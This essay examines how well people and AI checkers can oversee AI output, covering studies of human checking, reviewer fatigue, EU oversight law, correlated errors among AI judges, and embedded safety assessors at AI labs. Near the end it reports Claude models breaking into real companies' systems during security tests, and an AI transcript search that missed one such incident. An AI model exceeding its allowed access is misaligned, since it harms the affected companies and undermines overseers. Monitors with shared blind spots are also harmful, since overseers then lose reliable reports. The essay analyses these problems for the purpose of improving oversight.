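*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested whether people checked wrong AI answers more often than right ones. It found no significant difference when people had no information about the AI's uncertainty. When the interface showed how uncertain the AI was about its whole answer, people reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. They still accepted or rejected almost half the wrong answers without a search.

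Explanations can make people worse at checking AI answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about the contents of documents. Those who saw an AI-written explanation along with the document trusted the answers more and caught fewer errors than those who saw only the document. A fluent explanation may give people a reason to stop reading instead of finding the evidence themselves.

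### Fatigue and more intense work

Supervision can also be tiring. Wu and colleagues asked developers how demanding they found ten supervisory activities, such as understanding unfamiliar code and tracking changes across files. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of the activities very or extremely demanding.

In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) had 21 developers at the software company SAP rate the mental effort of each work task on a seven-point scale for four days in 2025. Tasks that involved AI scored about one point higher than other tasks of the same type and length. In the researchers' model, a task would have to be more than two hours longer to raise the score as much. However, developers may have used AI for harder tasks, and the researchers had encouraged them to use it for at least an hour a day. The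 participants also tended to say that working with AI took less mental effort overall.

A Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers found a similar pattern outside software. People whose AI work needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, 2026, *'AI brain fry' is real*). Reported productivity was higher among people who used up to three AI tools but dropped among those who used four or more.

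Researchers use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. In a survey covered by Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users reported it. Those workers reported 39% more major errors and 11% more minor ones, according to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it’s affecting your business*. People in demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and feel more tired, so the survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue.

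A field study at a 200-person American technology company suggests how the strain builds up. With a colleague's help, Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, observed the company for eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts, a writer for the university's business school, that people took on work that others used to do, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several tasks going at once. They often enjoyed working with AI in the moment but felt more stretched when they looked back. The study had no comparison group, so some of this may reflect a busy period at one company.

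Holding people responsible for AI output can lead them to check it more carefully, but it also takes more of their attention. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one practitioner who had to answer for AI-written work described checking it line by line and said, "it hasn't eased my cognitive load".

### Laws that require a human

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can get a loan. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to:

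- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop the system

Organisations that use these systems must give the job to people with the necessary training and authority. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

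These duties were to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per decision or say what share of errors an overseer should catch. It calls for overseers to stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent that tendency. Requiring two people to check helps only if they miss different errors. If each misses half the errors, a quarter get through when their misses are independent, and half get through when they miss the same ones.

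In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require. The policies may then make matters worse by making a faulty system seem acceptable. Suppose a regulator would ban software that wrongly rejects 5% of benefit claims. If the agency adds a reviewer who corrects one in ten of these mistakes, the error rate falls only to 4.5%, but the regulator may now allow the system. The reviewer also becomes easy to blame. Green proposes that agencies first show evidence that their form of oversight works, then submit the plan to public review.

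In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) put more of the responsibility on developers. They argue that current agents make oversight difficult and that long-term use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee them. They want developers to treat overseers' needs as seriously as the agents' abilities.

Supporters of human oversight can reply that an overseer can be useful without catching most errors, for example by hearing an appeal or shutting down a system that suddenly starts rejecting everyone. Article 14 also applies to a system's design, so regulators could use it against a company whose software makes checking impractical. That would answer part of Green's objection if regulators demanded tests with real overseers and planted errors, but not if they accepted a job title and a stop button as proof of oversight.

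### How long each decision gets

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reports that the American health insurer used software to flag medical claims where the treatment didn't match its list of accepted diagnoses, and that its doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. Ten seconds per claim would have taken more than 800 hours.

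Cigna disputed the report, saying the software used simple sorting rather than AI and mainly helped it pay for common, inexpensive procedures faster. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care, though patients could still face a bill. If the software only matches codes, a doctor may have little to add to a correct match. But then the doctor's signature shouldn't count as evidence that anyone made a medical judgement.

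Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed. He rejected Cigna's reading of a plan that left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director.

Time per decision is harder to work out for Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps the American military identify and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began in February 2026. One person checking them one after another would have had less than a minute and a half for each, while 100 people each working a 12-hour shift could have spent more than an hour on each. Nobody outside the military knows how many people checked the targets, and they could have checked some before the war began.

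One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

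A human decision is a weak safeguard if the person sees only the same outdated information as the software. An extra hour per target would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look for newer images or follow up on the warnings. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

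## Letting machines do the checking

Machines don't tire and can check work about as fast as agents produce it, so many companies now use them for part of the checking. Every method still needs some human attention, and the table lists the methods from the least attention per piece of work to the most.

| Method | What people still have to do |
|---|---|
| Tests | Decide what correct behaviour is, once |
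| Formal proof | Confirm that the formal statement says what they meant |
| AI reviewers | Deal with flagged work and sample the rest |
| AI-assisted judgement | Decide each case, with AI pointing out what matters |

### Tests and formal proof

A test takes human time when somebody writes or approves it, and almost none afterwards. If that takes an hour and the test then runs on 10,000 code changes, it takes about a third of a second of attention per change. But the test covers only the cases its author chose. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible inputs, so even a million tests leave nearly all of them untried.

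A formal proof covers every case. A person or an AI system writes the claim and each step of the argument in a language that a program can read, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Lean, the best-known such language, began at Microsoft in 2013 as a way to prove software correct. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to read it, which would take one person between 7,250 and 14,500 hours at 20 to 40 lines a minute, or roughly four to seven years of full-time work.

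Someone still has to read the statement that Lean checked. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 unless the author specifies a kind of number that can be negative. An author who forgot this could write a theorem that is formally correct but different from the one they intended. Reading the statement takes expertise, but far less time than reading the proof. If the statement and the definitions it uses fill 300 lines, an expert who spends five minutes on each line needs 25 hours, however long the proof is.

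One example is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, quantum computers have no exponential advantage in how much of the input they must read. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof in early November 2026. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson told his readers that he didn't yet understand the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it and understood it. The physicist Phiala Shanahan also examined the Lean version, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026).

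The Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation's *The Verification Shift* (2026) argues that having AI verify AI sometimes works in formal domains, but that strategy, policy and software design depend on context and judgement. Few fields outside formal domains can state their aims as exactly. Parts of a program can still have exact specifications. For example, a proof can show that a payroll system never pays anyone twice, but not that the company chose a sensible bonus scheme.

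### When people can't absorb what machines have proved

Mathematics is therefore the best case for machine checking, and in 2026 it produced more correct results than people could take in. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that some had Lean certificates and that apparently almost none had yet been understood by a human. If a specialist needed three months to understand each result, the whole set would take 93 years of one person's work. Mathematicians could easily do that much work between them, but only a handful of people may know enough to read any particular proof, and they have other things to do.

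One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which holds that certain optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on it for years and is married to Aaronson, found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model to state clearly what one part of the construction achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper. Lean had verified that the proof was correct, but its certificate didn't help explain why.

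Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points of a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, and that they had carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. Lean could have done much of the verifying. Simplifying is different because it saves every later reader time. If three authors spend 300 hours on it and save 200 readers five hours each, the readers gain 1,000 hours. Four researchers have similarly written their own exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof.

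Experts are also starting to accept results they have no time to read. Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem about quantum games in 2016 and had always meant to return to the stronger one. He received an AI proof of the stronger form during a busy week. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the proof is correct, partly because he had heard there was a Lean version. By late November, Aaronson was assuming that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he heard otherwise. This assumption takes almost no attention, and the labs' record of Lean-checked proofs makes it reasonable.

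People can accept a result much faster than they can absorb it. In the same month, Yupan Liu, working with AI, proved QIP(2) = PSPACE, meaning that two messages between a quantum prover and a verifier are as powerful as any polynomial number of them. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that it would have been one of the top results of 2025 in his field. But days after it appeared, he had to remind himself that it had happened. He expects that people may need years to understand the new proofs.

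A correct proof can still mislead people who haven't understood it. After the Aaronson-Ambainis announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist.

How much this backlog matters depends on what people want from mathematics. A programmer can use a faster algorithm without knowing why it works, and an AI system can build on a theorem that no human has read. But for someone who wants to understand primes or computation, the time spent understanding is part of the purpose, as it is for someone reading a novel. Lean removes most of the work of checking a proof, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to understand one.

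### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Outside mathematics, the usual substitute for a human reviewer is another AI system. How many errors get through depends on how often the checker misses the particular errors that the maker makes:

errors that get through = maker's error rate × share of those errors the checker misses

Suppose the maker gets 10% of its work wrong. If the checker independently misses 10% of those errors, 1% of the work gets through with an error. If the checker misses half of them because it shares the maker's faults, 5% does.

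Adding more checkers helps much less in the shared case. Suppose 44% of the maker's errors are invisible to every checker, and each checker independently misses 10% of the rest. One checker then misses about half of all errors, as before.

| AI checkers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if checkers share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 1% | 5% |
| Two | 0.1% | 4.5% |
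| Three | 0.01% | 4.4% |

A company that assumes its three checkers make mistakes independently would expect them to leave one error in 10,000 pieces of work, but they actually leave more than 400. Catalini and colleagues warn of this danger when they say that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence".

### How alike different models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

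| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if picked at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more than others, but using a checker from a different company didn't guarantee independence. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity, and found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

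These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The random baseline treats all wrong answers as equally tempting, but exam writers include some that would fool a person too. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will appear to share an error, and such questions make up more of the recorded errors as models improve. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Kim and colleagues then used some models to judge the others' answers. A judge that compares each answer with its own will pass any mistake it has also made. On 100 questions that both models get wrong, the judge would pass 60 wrong answers at the HELM average, compared with 33 if the mistakes were unrelated. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. They underrated more accurate ones, because they marked down right answers to questions they had got wrong. Companies that use an older,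 trusted model to check a newer one should also expect it to mark some right answers wrong.

An AI reviewer can run the code, open the cited document or recalculate the total instead of relying on its own judgment. What it misses then depends less on its prior assumptions. Giving a checker different evidence may therefore do more to make its errors independent than choosing one built by a different company.

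### Why triage can work anyway

Osmani says that having agents sort his pull requests has changed how he spends his time. He says his best way to keep up with the extra code is to use the tools that generate it. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent, and the number of Copilot reviews has grown tenfold in under a year. Developers evidently find the reviews useful, but the growth figures don't measure how many bugs the reviews miss.

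Osmani's experience doesn't contradict the warning from Catalini and colleagues, because an agent's mistakes have different consequences in triage than in approval. Suppose a maintainer gets 100 pull requests, ten of them good, and reading each takes 15 minutes. An agent picks out 20, including eight of the good ones. The maintainer spends five hours instead of 25 and loses two useful contributions, which their authors can resubmit. Nothing bad gets in without a person reading it. If the agent's approval were final, any bad pull requests it approved would go into the program unread.

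Random checks of the work an AI checker has passed can reveal a blind spot it shares with the maker. In the example with a 10% error rate, a sample of 100 passed items would contain about one error if the checker's misses were independent and about five if it shared the maker's blind spot. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend comparing each judge's judgments with known correct answers, separately for every model it judges.

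Anthropic has used AI reviewers on a far larger scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, and Anthropic's staff came across that set while gathering material to share with the evaluator METR.

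Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Reading them at a minute each would have taken 77 people a year. The search found the four known cases again and nothing else as serious. This is some evidence that the search works, but the researchers already knew what those cases looked like, and Claude never saw the 98% of transcripts that the first scan set aside. Claude was also judging the conduct of other Claude models, whose blind spots it is most likely to share.

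### Helping people judge what they couldn't judge alone

When a person has to make a decision but can't evaluate the work without help, AI systems can draw attention to what matters. The simplest method is critique, in which a model lists possible faults for a person to confirm or dismiss. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring AI errors, trainers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also invented faults, which waste a reviewer's time. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer invented ones.

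In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. In theory, the judge only needs to follow the point where the debaters disagree, not the whole argument. If an argument has 1,024 steps and the debaters can keep agreeing on which half contains the dispute, ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single step. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people judged questions about stories they hadn't read, while the debaters could quote from the text. The judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without debate.

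These experiments used weaker models than today's and questions with known answers, so they are only modest evidence about whether debate would work on something like a research strategy. Debate also fails if both debaters miss the same error, since neither will point it out. The judge still has to read every debate, so the method mainly improves human decisions, while triage reduces the number of decisions people have to make.

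### Overseeing AI itself

AI companies now face the same problem with evidence about their own models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to a blog post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anyone could read it in a day or two, but checking whether it is right takes much longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the main risk assessment. That review could catch gaps in the argument, but it is questionable evidence about whether Claude can be trusted.

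Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The review was light, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

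Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced much deeper access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with four groups of outside assessors. One of them, the safety organisation Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

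Six people working 40 hours a week for four months have about 4,100 hours. At a minute each, they could read 245,000 transcripts, or one in 2,000 of those in Anthropic's search. That is enough to estimate how often a common fault occurs. If 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts contain no sign of a given behaviour, the assessors can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000. Reading those 3,000 at five minutes each takes 250 hours. Finding rare events takes far more reading. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of Anthropic's four incidents by reading at random, the assessors would have to read more than half of the 481 million transcripts.

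A small team can cover more by testing a company's monitoring with planted examples of bad behaviour, much as airports test their X-ray staff. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, and the two have provisionally agreed to do it again, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The result of such a test would apply to everything the monitors read, though a model that hides its intentions might not behave like the planted examples.

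The other way to manage with few people is to narrow the job. METR's first assessment of alignment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

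More assessors wouldn't solve the whole problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A mathematician can read one formal statement and let Lean check 17 million lines, but METR's staff have to decide what claim to check and then weigh evidence that supports several readings.

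The public also has to take much of their work on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. In a companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.
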